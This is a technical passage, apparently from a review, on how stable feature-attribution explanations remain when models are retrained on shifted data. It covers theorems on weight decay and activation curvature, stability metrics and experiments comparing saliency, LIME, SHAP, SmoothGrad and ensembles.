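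The example also shows how loose the first theorem can be. For γ = 1, the average distance d is 0.5 and the loss changes by at most 1.28 per unit of income, so L·d is 0.64. The new data are harder to fit, so C drops out, and the limit is √0.64 = 0.8. The parameter moved by 0.044, about 18 times less. For γ = 0 the limit is infinite, although the parameter moved by only 0.16. Meyer and colleagues intend the theorems to predict which modelling choices will help, not to give tight numerical estimates, and they test those predictions in experiments that a later section covers.

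### How realistic are the assumptions?

Meyer and colleagues' main text defines distance using only the applicants' features, not whether they repaid, which makes the theorem false as stated. Suppose that every outcome in the ridge example reverses, so that high earners default and low earners repay, while incomes stay the same. The distance between the datasets is then zero. The model fits both equally well, so C is also zero, and the theorem implies that the parameter cannot change. But with γ = 1, it changes from 0.4 to −0.4.

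The proof in the appendix avoids this problem by including the outcome in each record, so the theorem also applies to concept drift. The bank then has to decide how much a changed outcome counts compared with a change in income, and L has to cover changes in outcomes as well.

The one-to-one pairing also requires datasets of equal size, but a bank that adds a year of records to its old data has a larger dataset than before. Meyer and colleagues face this problem when they compare a model trained on health data from before 2012 with one trained on the full dataset. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, solves it by allowing one record to be split among several partners. It treats each dataset as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. The step in the proof that uses L also works with the earth mover's distance. *Optimal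 Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) includes a proof that splitting cannot lower the distance when the datasets are the same size and every record has equal weight, so the earth mover's distance then equals the average Hungarian distance.

Meyer and colleagues further assume that training finds a unique lowest point. Ridge regression with weight decay has one, but neural networks generally don't. Swapping two hidden units with different weights gives a network with different parameters but exactly the same outputs, gradients and penalty, so there are at least two equally low points. Meyer and colleagues point out that their theorems give sufficient but not necessary conditions for stability. The swap shows why, since the parameters of two models can be far apart while all their explanations agree.

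Fine-tuning makes the assumption more plausible than retraining from a new random start does, because fine-tuning begins at the old lowest point and usually ends nearby. However, Meyer and colleagues suggest that with more noise, the nearest low point may be a different one.

Treating the valley as a bowl hides a gap in the proof. According to the appendix, the loss without the penalty bends upwards in every direction at θ₂ because θ₂ is optimal. But θ₂ is optimal for the loss with the penalty, which guarantees only that the combined loss doesn't bend downwards there. The data could bend it slightly downwards in some direction while the penalty makes up the difference. For γ = 0.001, one of the values Meyer and colleagues use, the proof takes the lowest eigenvalue to be at least 0.002. If the data contributed −0.0015 in the flattest direction, only 0.0005 would remain, and the limit on the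 parameters would double.

Measurements of neural networks suggest that this can happen. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) reports negative eigenvalues at the end of training, though they were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) relies on the same bowl approximation and acknowledges that negative eigenvalues conflict with it. The theorem depends on how the negative eigenvalues compare with γ, and one that is tiny next to the largest eigenvalue can still cancel most of a small penalty.

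Flat directions are even more common. According to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), many studies have found that the Hessian has a few large eigenvalues and that the vast majority are zero. Only weight decay holds the parameters in place along the flat directions, so the limit depends heavily on γ. The limit may also be far too pessimistic, because moving along a flat direction often has little effect on what the model computes.

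The second theorem assumes that the features are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Real incomes are skewed and correlated with credit scores, but the proof mainly needs each feature's average square to be one, which a bank can arrange by rescaling its data. The restriction to one hidden layer is more serious. Meyer and colleagues' experiments use networks with five layers, so the theorem can only suggest what to expect there.

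### Older results on the stability of training

Learning theorists studied how changes in the data affect training long before anyone applied the question to explanations. They mostly wanted to know whether a model's error on its training data is a good guide to its error on new cases. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a training procedure uniformly stable if removing any one record changes the loss on every possible case by at most a small amount. They prove that if this amount shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records, the model's training error is likely to be close to its error on new cases.

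For a broad class of models trained with a penalty like weight decay, they show that the amount is at most σ²κ²/(2λm). Here m is the number of records, λ is the strength of the penalty, σ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and κ limits the size of the records. An intermediate step in the proof applies directly to explanations, because for a linear model it limits the change in the weights, which are the gradient, to κσ/(2λm). One borrower in a dataset of 100,000 therefore has very little influence on anyone's explanation.

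Dataset shift is harder because many records change at once, and the new ones may come from a different population. If a bank replaces a tenth of its records, a larger dataset means more replacements, so adding up their effects gives a limit that no longer shrinks as the dataset grows.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's limits are also proportional to 1/λ, whereas Meyer and colleagues' theorem has a square root. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies models that change the data they are later applied to, proves that the parameters move at most in proportion to the earth mover's distance between the old and new data when the loss is smooth and curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The proof compares the slopes of the loss instead of its heights. At the old lowest point, the slope was zero on the old data. A small shift in the data can produce only a small slope there, and because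 the loss curves upwards by at least that fixed amount, a small slope means that the new lowest point is close.

Comparing slopes gives a much tighter limit when the shift is small. If the noise in the ridge example were 0.05 instead of 0.5, with γ = 1, comparing slopes would limit the movement to about 0.09 and comparing heights would limit it to about 0.24. The actual movement would be 0.0005. But with the original noise of 0.5, comparing slopes gives a limit of 1.1, which is worse than the 0.8 from Meyer and colleagues' theorem.

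All these proofs assume that training reaches the lowest point of the loss. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) instead analyzes stochastic gradient descent step by step. This standard method for training neural networks repeatedly picks a record at random and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on it. If two training runs start from the same parameters and pick records in the same order, but their datasets differ in one record out of n, each step has a 1/n chance of picking the record that differs. The runs use different records only at those steps.

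How the gap changes afterwards depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and the steps are small enough, training on a shared record cannot widen the gap. The expected gap is then at most proportional to the sum of the step sizes divided by n, so training twice as long with the same step size doubles this limit. If the loss also bends upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, shared records bring the runs closer together and the limit doesn't depend on the length of training. For neural networks, whose loss can bend downwards, even a shared record can push the runs apart. Weight decay reduces this effect and, if strong enough, reverses it.

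Hardt and colleagues' results for neural networks require step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken so far. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) relaxes this requirement for a class that includes many ReLU networks. Dataset shift still poses the same difficulty as it did for Bousquet and Elisseeff. When noise affects every income in the data, the updates in the two runs differ slightly at every step, and a larger dataset no longer keeps the runs close together.

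## How is the stability of a feature explanation measured, and how stable are common methods?

The theorems limit how far gradients can move on average, but a refused applicant receives a short list of reasons, and she will notice if one of them disappears or starts to count in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore measure stability both as the distance between two full sets of feature scores and as the agreement between their top-ranked features.

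### Distances and top-K scores

The distance is usually Euclidean (ℓ2). Meyer and colleagues compute the distance between the old and new models' gradients at each test record, then average over records. This average is meaningful only relative to the length of a typical gradient. In one of their experiments it was 0.150, which would be a trivial change if a typical gradient had length 5 and a drastic one if it had length 0.1.

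Three metrics adapted from earlier work measure the stability of lists of reasons. Each metric compares the top K features (those with the largest absolute scores) of two explanations.

- Sign Agreement (SA) is the fraction of the K features that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Consistent Direction of Contribution (CDC) is 1 if every feature in either list has the same sign under both models, and 0 otherwise.
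- Signed-Set Agreement (SSA) is 1 if both lists contain the same features with the same signs, in any order, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two models give one applicant the following scores, where a positive score counts towards refusal, and K is 3.

| | Income | Debt | Age | Savings | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | income, debt, age |
| Model B | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.35 | income, savings, debt |

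Income and debt appear in both lists with the same signs, so SA is 2/3. Age counts against her under model A and for her under model B, so CDC is 0. The lists don't contain exactly the same features, so SSA is also 0. The ℓ2 distance is about 0.52. If model B had given age a score of 0.1 instead of −0.1, CDC would rise to 1, while SA and SSA would stay the same.

SSA is 1 exactly when SA is 1, so the average SSA over many people is the share of people whose whole list survives. None of the three scores depends on the order within the list. If income fell from first place to third, all three scores could still be perfect, but a bank that had called income the main reason would now be wrong.

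### The 2023 experiments

Meyer and colleagues used three public datasets with numerical features and a yes-or-no outcome. HELOC contains 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 23 features. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,928 records with 18 health and economic features, and the model predicts whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. Adult has 32,561 people and six features, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.

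All the neural networks had five layers of 50 units and used ReLU activation, except in the experiments on softplus. For HELOC and Adult, the researchers created a shift by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training record. For WHO, they used a temporal split, training the first model on data from before 2012 and the second on data from all years.

Each experiment had ten trials. In the noise experiments, each trial had one base model and ten more models, each trained on a differently noised copy of the data. The published figures are averages over trials, with the interquartile range.

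In the fine-tuning test, the base model trained until its loss reached a minimum, which took 500 passes through the data for HELOC and Adult and 4,000 for WHO. It was then fine-tuned on the shifted data with a lower learning rate (smaller steps). In the retraining test, training stopped once accuracy levelled off, after 30 passes for HELOC and Adult and 80 for WHO, and the second network started from the same random values as the first. Test accuracy was around 75% on HELOC, 85% on Adult and 93% on WHO, with little difference between the models compared.

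Neither shift is much like a recession, because the noise adds random error to every feature without making any of them more relevant to repayment, and the later WHO dataset still contains all the earlier records.

### How the methods compare

The scores below are for K = 5, after retraining ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001. The noise on HELOC and Adult had a standard deviation of 0.1. Meyer and colleagues scored saliency and SmoothGrad on every test record. They scored LIME and kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from a sample of feature subsets, on only 100 records chosen at random.

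| | HELOC: SA | HELOC: CDC | HELOC: SSA | WHO: SSA | Adult: SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On HELOC, saliency kept the same five features with the same signs for 1% of people, compared with 7% for LIME, 9% for kernel SHAP and 90% for SmoothGrad. Saliency's SA of 0.55 means that nearly three of the five features remained on average, but a single replacement is enough to bring a person's SSA down to 0.

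LIME and SHAP have similar SSA scores on HELOC, but their explanations change in different ways. At least one leading feature changed sign for 84% of people with LIME but only 21% with SHAP, so for most people SHAP's list changed because other features entered it. A change of sign is probably worse for an applicant, since she may have spent a year reducing something that helps her under the new model.

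SmoothGrad was the most stable method on all three datasets, while the ranking of the other methods varied. Meyer and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's averaging makes it more stable, although a stable explanation isn't necessarily useful. LIME was far more stable than SHAP on Adult but slightly less stable on HELOC, so these results don't show which method is more stable in general.

Small gaps between LIME and SHAP don't mean much. The paper reports scores for WHO in both the main text and an appendix, apparently for the same network and weight decay. The appendix doesn't state K, but its saliency and SmoothGrad scores are within 0.01 of the main text's top-three scores. But LIME's CDC is 0.35 in one table and 0.52 in the other, and SHAP's SSA is 0.13 in one and 0.21 in the other. Meyer and colleagues don't explain these differences. A likely reason is that LIME and SHAP use random samples,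 and the researchers also randomly chose the 100 people they scored.

### What else moves the score

The number of features in a dataset affects SA, apart from any change in the model. Adult has six features, so any two lists of five share at least four. If two methods picked their five features at random but always got the signs right, SA on Adult would average 0.83, close to saliency's 0.85. On HELOC it would average 0.22. The two random lists would contain the same five features for one person in six on Adult, but only one in 33,649 on HELOC. Scores for K = 5 therefore can't be compared across datasets without adjusting for the number of features.

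Randomness inside some explanation methods also affects stability. Saliency involves no sampling, so explaining the same person twice gives the same answer. LIME generates its altered copies at random. SHAP usually compares the person with a random sample of people, called the background, and when there are many features it also samples which subsets of them to reveal. Meyer and colleagues attribute LIME's instability mostly to the number of copies it used.

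Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much of the disagreement between explanations comes from SHAP and how much from the model. They changed the random seed either for training the model or for drawing a background sample of 100 people, and kept the other seed fixed. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. In their opening example, a model trained on German credit data rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the most important features. A second run, on the same model and applicant, ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest.

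Changing the training seed generally caused more disagreement on the two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 records, while changing the background caused more on the two larger ones, with about 45,000 records each. For a transformer trained on Give Me Some Credit, one of the larger datasets, the top-ranked of the ten features differed between two SHAP runs on the same model in 42.9% of comparisons.

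The choice of measure can hide instability. Hwang and colleagues built reference levels of disagreement from artificial sets of scores and from rankings shuffled by set amounts, then counted how often pairs of real runs disagreed more than the lowest reference level. For the same transformer, this happened in 49% of comparisons when they looked at which features were in the top three, but in about 0% when they used ℓ2 distance. Both results can hold because a tiny change in scores can reorder nearly tied features. The near-zero result also depends on how the researchers set the reference level for distances, so it doesn't show that the explanations were stable.

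A bank could make SHAP repeatable by fixing the background data, but this can simply choose one of many possible explanations. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the training data into clusters and used those as the background, repeat runs agreed much more closely. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from the lists based on the full training data by more than the reference level.

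Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured how stable explanations are under sampling noise. They explained each of 50 records 50 times with the same model, which gave every feature a distribution of importance scores. They then measured how far apart the features' distributions were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least 0.9 apart from one another. In a simulation that confined importance scores to a fixed range, k fell as the number of features rose because the scores were closer together.

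SHAP usually did better than LIME on this measure, and on two of the four datasets, including one on diabetes, it gave practically the same explanation every time. Hwang and colleagues also used diabetes data but found variation, probably because they redrew the background sample for each run, while Conti and colleagues appear to have kept it fixed. Eight features have only 256 subsets, so kernel SHAP can try them all, and the background sample is the main remaining source of randomness. HELOC's 23 features have more than eight million subsets, so kernel SHAP has to sample them even when the background is fixed.

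### The baseline for a shift

A drop in agreement after a shift therefore combines several effects. To isolate the shift's effect, an analyst needs a series of comparisons, each adding one source of variation. The SA scores below are invented.

| Comparison | Source of variation added | SA |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, explained twice | Sampling in the explanation method | 0.95 |
| Two models, same data, different random starts | Randomness in training | 0.80 |
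| Two models, different samples of the old population | Which people happened to be in the data | 0.75 |
| One model from the old population, one from the new | The shift | 0.70 |

The shift added just 0.05 to the disagreement of 0.30 in the last row, but an analyst who had only that row might attribute all of it to the shift. The effects may not be additive in practice, but the third row is still the right baseline for the fourth because it measures how much explanations change when a bank collects new data and nothing about its applicants has changed.

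An algorithm in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) provides something close to that third row. It splits the data into k parts and trains k models, leaving out a different part each time. For each record, it compares the explanation from the model trained without that record with the explanations from the models trained on it. It stores the distances in two groups, one for pairs of models that both predict the record correctly and one for pairs where only one does. This separation is helpful because two models that make different predictions for a person should have different explanations.

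Meyer and colleagues controlled for part of this by giving both networks the same starting values. When they varied the size of the noise, saliency's SA on HELOC fell sharply only once σ exceeded 0.1, so larger shifts clearly made explanations less stable. But they didn't report a comparison between two clean samples of the same population. Sampling in the explanation method can't explain their 1% for saliency, which uses no sampling, but it may explain much of the 7% and 9% for LIME and SHAP. A bank that doesn't reuse its old starting values will probably get lower scores than these.

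### The same network under two methods

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that stability depends on both the model and the explanation method, so a claim of stability means little unless it names the method.

Three image networks, pretrained on ordinary photographs, sorted chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. Training on the X-rays updated only the final layer for the first ten passes through the data, then the whole network for ten more. All three networks ended with an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) above 99%.

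Elangovan and Ting then compared explanations from before and after the second stage, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. They used two explanation methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which use gradients to produce a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction. LayerCAM weights each location by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ combines gradients across the image. The score is the area highlighted in both the before and after heat maps divided by the area highlighted in at least one of them, so 1 means the highlighted area did not change.

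| | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable under both, so the paper's claim that the ranking completely reverses is too strong.

The change in the top-ranked model also depends on a fragile lead. InceptionV3 leads DenseNet201 under LayerCAM only because of the tuberculosis images, and DenseNet201 does better on normal and COVID-19 images. Tuberculosis makes up 4% of the test images but gets 53% of the weight in these averages, which give rare classes more weight. An appendix reports a lead of only 0.019 and describes the effect as negligible. That figure probably weights every image equally, since weighting the classes by their share of the test images gives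 almost the same number.

The drops in InceptionV3's own score, from 0.777 to 0.643 and, on COVID-19 images, from 0.720 to 0.404, are more convincing evidence. Testing this network only with LayerCAM would have led to badly wrong expectations about how its Grad-CAM++ explanations would behave.

The experiment involved fine-tuning on images, and the data didn't shift between the two stages. Unfreezing a whole network is also a bigger change than a bank's routine update. The experiment therefore doesn't show that methods such as SHAP and LIME would swap ranks on credit models, but it does give a bank good reason to measure stability with the explanation method it uses.

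### Newer measures

Some recent measures with "stability" or "reliability" in their names keep the model fixed. K-stability, for example, compares repeated runs on a single model. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines another, the stability rate. To compute it, the method masks every feature that the explanation did not select, then restores up to r of them at random. The stability rate is the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a network classifies an image as a loggerhead turtle from the selected parts, but restoring three more parts changes the prediction to coral reef.

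An analyst can estimate this rate for any model by sampling. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), so 150 samples are enough for an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence. The guarantee covers only the current model and doesn't extend to one that later replaces it.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) presents an Explanation Reliability Index, and one part of it, ERI-M, does account for a changing model. ERI-M takes the distance Δ between the explanations of two models, which can be successive stages of one training run or two runs with different seeds, and converts it to a score of 1/(1 + Δ). The two models in the earlier four-feature example, 0.52 apart, would score 0.66. Like ℓ2 distance, the score depends on scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten would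 lower it without changing anyone's list of reasons. The published results also need checking, since one table gives SHAP a drift of −0.29 and a distance can't be negative.

Another part of the index, ERI-D, covers a shift in the population, but it compares average explanations under one model. If income's score rises by 0.3 for half the applicants and falls by 0.3 for the other half, the average stays the same and ERI-D is a perfect 1.

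Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) designed the measures in *Delta-Audit* for model updates. They compute attributions by occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time with a typical value and records how far the output falls, then subtract the old model's attributions from the new model's. They measure the total size of the difference, the overlap between the two models' top-ten feature lists, and the correlation across cases between the change in the explanation and the change in the output.

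Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 model updates across five types of model and three standard datasets. On breast cancer data, limiting the depth of the trees in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, changed the attributions a great deal, and the correlation between changes in attributions and changes in output was 0.94. On images of handwritten digits, changing a nearest-neighbour model to use ten similar cases instead of five also changed the attributions a great deal, but the correlation was only 0.28. As an engineering default for small tabular datasets, Hemmat and Fatemi would treat an update as risky if the attributions change substantially and the correlation is below 0.2.

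One of their measures, the Delta Conservation Error, would miss the problem in the bank example. It compares the sum of the attribution changes with the change in output. When the bank swapped its weights, the applicant's two SHAP scores changed by +3 and −3, which sum to zero. Her total score didn't change either, so the error is zero even though her main reason changed. The sum of the absolute changes is 6, which reveals the difference.

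Hemmat and Fatemi changed the models' settings and kept the training data the same. Their measures would work equally well for a model retrained on shifted data, but their results don't show how large the differences would then be.

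## Which training choices keep feature explanations stable?

The theorems point to two settings that developers control, weight decay strength and the curvature of the activation function. Meyer and colleagues tested both, along with fine-tuning and several routine training settings. Their WHO results are the most useful because they include distances, top-K scores and accuracy for the same networks. Each row below compares the gradient explanations of a network trained on the pre-2012 data with those of one retrained on the full dataset.

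| Network | Average change in gradient | Same top three features and signs | No leading feature changes sign | Test accuracy, first and second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, γ = 0 | 0.295 | 19% | 80% | 93.3%, 93.7% |
| ReLU, γ = 0.001 | 0.150 | 18% | 83% | 93.9%, 93.7% |
| ReLU, γ = 0.01 | 0.003 | 30% | 95% | 93.4%, 92.5% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.102 | 29% | 94% | 92.9%, 93.2% |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.076 | 39% | 97% | 91.5%, 92.6% |

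The third and fourth columns are the average SSA and CDC scores, apparently for K = 3. Both softplus networks used a weight decay of 0.001.

### Weight decay

Raising γ from 0 to 0.001 halves the average change in the gradient, and raising it to 0.01 reduces that change by another factor of 50. The second increase affects the parameters much less, reducing their average change from 3.50 to 1.79.

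Part of the reason is that weight decay shrinks the gradients, as it did in the ridge example, and this effect is larger in a deep network. A network with five hidden layers has six sets of weights, and its gradient is a sum of products that each contain one weight from every set. If stronger weight decay halved all the weights and the same units stayed active, the gradient would shrink to 1/64 of its size. The distance between two explanations would shrink by the same factor, even if the order of the features changed as much as before.

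The top-K scores don't depend on scale, and they improve far less. Between γ = 0 and γ = 0.001, the share of records that keep the same three features goes from 19% to 18%, so the halved distance probably comes almost entirely from shrinkage. Raising γ to 0.01 does improve stability. The share rises to 30%, and the share of records with a change of sign falls from 17% to 5%. But 70% of records still get a different list, which would be very unlikely if the scores had become 50 times steadier relative to their size. Calculating exactly how much of the change is shrinkage and how much is stability would require the length of a typical gradient, which Meyer and colleagues don't report.

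Other explanation methods show a similar pattern. At the three levels of weight decay, SHAP's list stays the same for 19%, 21% and 29% of records, and LIME's for 27%, 25% and 32%. SmoothGrad's list stays the same for 91% of records at all three levels.

Meyer and colleagues advise using the largest weight decay that doesn't affect accuracy. In the table, γ = 0.01 may already be slightly too large, since the second network is 1.2 percentage points less accurate than with γ = 0.001.

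### Curvature

Softplus replaces ReLU's sharp corner with a bend. Its formula is log(1 + e^(βx))/β, where x is the weighted sum that a hidden unit receives, and its slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as x increases by about 0.44 when β = 10 and about 0.88 when β = 5, so halving β doubles the width of the bend.

The width of softplus's smooth bend matters for units whose weighted sum is close to zero, because retraining can change the sign of that sum. With ReLU, the sign change removes the unit's entire contribution to the applicant's gradient or adds one where there was none, whereas with softplus the contribution only grows or shrinks somewhat.

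On the WHO data, replacing ReLU with softplus reduced the change in the gradient from 0.150 to 0.102 with β = 10 and to 0.076 with β = 5. Strong weight decay reduced it much further, to 0.003, but kept the same top-three list for only 30% of records, compared with 39% for softplus with β = 5. A bank that compared the two options by gradient change alone would therefore pick the one that changes more people's reasons. Softplus has this advantage only for saliency, since the two options score about the same with LIME and SHAP.

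Setting β = 5 lowers accuracy slightly but consistently. The first network makes 8.5 errors per 100 cases instead of 6.1, and both the retrained and the fine-tuned softplus networks are about one point less accurate than their ReLU equivalents. Setting β = 10 does not consistently lower accuracy. Meyer and colleagues saw a slight drop in accuracy on the Adult dataset with β = 2.

HELOC and Adult mostly showed the same trends after the researchers added noise to the training data, although softplus helped only slightly when they fine-tuned on Adult. The evidence for both interventions comes from three small tabular datasets, two with artificial noise and one with a single shift over time. Meyer and colleagues note that they didn't test geographic shifts or corrections to faulty data.

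Softplus also causes a problem in deep networks, because it outputs log(2)/β instead of zero when its input is zero, and this excess accumulates from layer to layer. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, subtract the excess, let training choose β for each layer, and penalize high values of β. They also limit how far each layer can stretch its inputs. They divide the curvature by the length of the gradient so that scaling a model down doesn't make it look smoother.

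On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a standard network had a normalised curvature of 271 and an accuracy of 77.4%. The low-curvature network had a curvature of 70 and an accuracy of 77.3%, but each pass through the data took about 60% longer. Ordinary softplus with weight decay also gave a curvature of 70, with an accuracy of 77.4% and no extra training time. Adding a penalty on the gradient's length to the low-curvature network reduced its curvature to 25, but training took three and a half times as long as for the standard network.

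Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients in their smoothest networks were about ten times steadier under random image noise. They changed only the input and held the model fixed, so the result doesn't show what retraining would do. The weight decay experiments in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) have the same limitation, because they also perturb only the inputs.

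### Fine-tuning and the path of training

Fine-tuning keeps the parameters much closer to their old values than retraining does. For ReLU networks with γ = 0.001 on the WHO data, the average parameter change was 1.53 after fine-tuning and 3.50 after retraining. The gradient changes were much closer to each other, at 0.122 after fine-tuning and 0.150 after retraining. With softplus and β = 5, they were nearly equal, at 0.070 and 0.076. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the retrained networks end up further apart overall but behave similarly in the regions where the test records lie.

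This comparison may understate the benefit of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned networks had already trained for far longer than the retrained ones, and longer training made explanations less stable in another of Meyer and colleagues' experiments. But they measured fine-tuned networks only by distances, so it's unclear how many records would have kept the same list of reasons. Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray experiment also showed that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee stable explanations.

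A bank that retrains from scratch can still influence how much the new model differs from the old one. Meyer and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the noisy HELOC data and compared the base and retrained networks after every pass through the data. Explanations were less stable with a higher learning rate, less decay of the learning rate during training, smaller batches (the groups of records used for each update), and more passes for the base network.

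They explain all four results by the paths that training takes. The base network and the retrained network start from the same parameters, but their data differ, so each update pushes them in slightly different directions. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, and smaller batches mean more updates per pass, so in both cases the paths can move further apart. Decaying the learning rate makes later updates smaller.

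The clearest evidence for this account came from varying the number of training passes. The retrained network most resembled the base network after about 20 passes, whether the base network had trained for 20 passes or 60. In the 60-pass case, further training moved the retrained network away from the base network, apparently because their training paths had already separated too far for more training to bring the networks closer.

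If this account is right, the benefit of early stopping depends on a shared starting point. Two barely trained networks will agree because both are still near that point, so a bank that draws new random starting values each time would lose this benefit. Early stopping also departs from the theorems' assumption that training reaches the lowest point of the loss, and a network that stops too soon hasn't learned to predict repayment. Meyer and colleagues found that multiplying the learning rate by 0.9 at each decay step effectively ended training after about 20 passes.

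### Tree models

Decision trees split applicants using yes-or-no questions, so they have no useful gradient and the theorems don't cover them. Meyer and colleagues suspected that limiting a tree model's complexity would have much the same effect as softplus and weight decay. They tested this on HELOC with added noise, using LIME and SHAP, and got mixed results.

- For single decision trees, shallower trees had more stable explanations when the noise was small, but the advantage could disappear as it grew.
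- Random forests were generally much more stable than single trees. Limiting their depth usually helped SHAP, but with LIME the forests of depth 5 were less stable than deeper ones.
- XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and has a penalty λ that restrains each tree's output. A higher λ made SHAP explanations more stable. LIME's results were erratic, and adding noise to the data sometimes even increased its stability.

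Meyer and colleagues call these results preliminary. They left out the WHO data because a single temporal comparison was too noisy to interpret.

Simpler models aren't always steadier. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier with about as many parameters as training records can't both fit those records almost perfectly and keep typical inputs far from its decision boundary. In their experiments on images, wider networks kept inputs further from the boundary, while traditional measures based on weight size had little predictive value. These results concern how steady a fixed model's predictions are. Whether wider networks also have steadier explanations after retraining is an open question, since Meyer and colleagues used only one network size.

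### Averaging over many models

Another approach, suggested by the stability of random forests, is to average several models so that arbitrary details of any one training run matter less. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) show how much these details can matter. They prove that two classifiers can make the same decision on every input yet have completely different gradients, except close to the decision boundary. On German Credit, a dataset with 800 training records, pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed shared on average between one and two of their top five features. Pairs whose training data differed by one record shared between two and three.

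Their remedy is to train several networks and take a majority vote. The ensemble abstains unless a statistical test shows that the majority is unlikely to be due to chance. At the 5% significance level they used, at least nine networks in an ensemble of ten must agree. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% chance of arising from coin flips.

When ensembles had ten or more networks, no two of them gave opposite decisions to anyone in the test data. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 2.3% of cases in a Taiwanese credit dataset but 16.5% in German Credit, and a lender would need some other way to decide those cases. For explanations, Black and colleagues average the networks' gradients. Even without abstention, this doubled agreement on their main measures, on average.

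Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, tested averaging networks on five financial datasets. They trained 1,000 networks per dataset, changing only the random seed. On Give Me Some Credit, the typical chance that a person's top five gradient features and their signs stayed the same rose from 50% with single networks to 95% with ensembles of 20. On HELOC, single networks almost never agreed on the whole list, and it took ensembles of 12 to reach about 40%.

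Two techniques reduce the number of networks that must be trained. One averages many copies of each network, each with small random changes to its first layer. The other finds a path between two trained networks along which the loss stays low, then averages networks sampled from it. Together they reached 40% on HELOC with two trained networks. The ensembles were generally more accurate than single networks, but each prediction requires running every network in the ensemble.

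The same experiments cast doubt on SmoothGrad's apparent stability. On HELOC, SmoothGrad kept the same five features and signs for only 6% of people when Ley and colleagues changed the seed, and with it the random start, but for 90% when Meyer and colleagues kept the start fixed and added noise to the data. Unlike Meyer and colleagues, Ley and colleagues also left out weight decay because it might have hidden the variation they wanted to study, and the two groups used networks of different shapes. We can't tell which difference caused the gap, but a bank that doesn't reuse its random start shouldn't count on 90%. Averaging four networks raised the 6% to 25%, and adding both techniques raised it to 55%.

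Neither group retrained an ensemble on shifted data. Averaging should remove much of the disagreement that comes from random starts, but if a recession makes credit history more important than income, the average of 20 retrained networks will reflect that change too. *RoSHAP* (2026) averages at a later stage, without changing the training procedure. It refits the model on many random resamples of the data and ranks features by how large and how consistent their SHAP scores are.

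### Choosing a new model that resembles the old one

A bank can also make it an explicit goal of retraining to keep each new model similar to the last. In *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024) limit how much predictive power each model may lose, then look for the sequence of models that changes least within that limit.

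Suppose a bank has two candidate models for each year. The best model for 2025 gives income an importance of 0.8, and the best for 2026 gives it 0.3. The runners-up, whose errors are only 1% higher, give it 0.6 and 0.55. Income's importance changes by 0.5 if the bank picks the best model each year, but by only 0.05 if it picks the runners-up. With many candidates and many years, choosing one model per year becomes a shortest-path problem, which a computer can solve efficiently.

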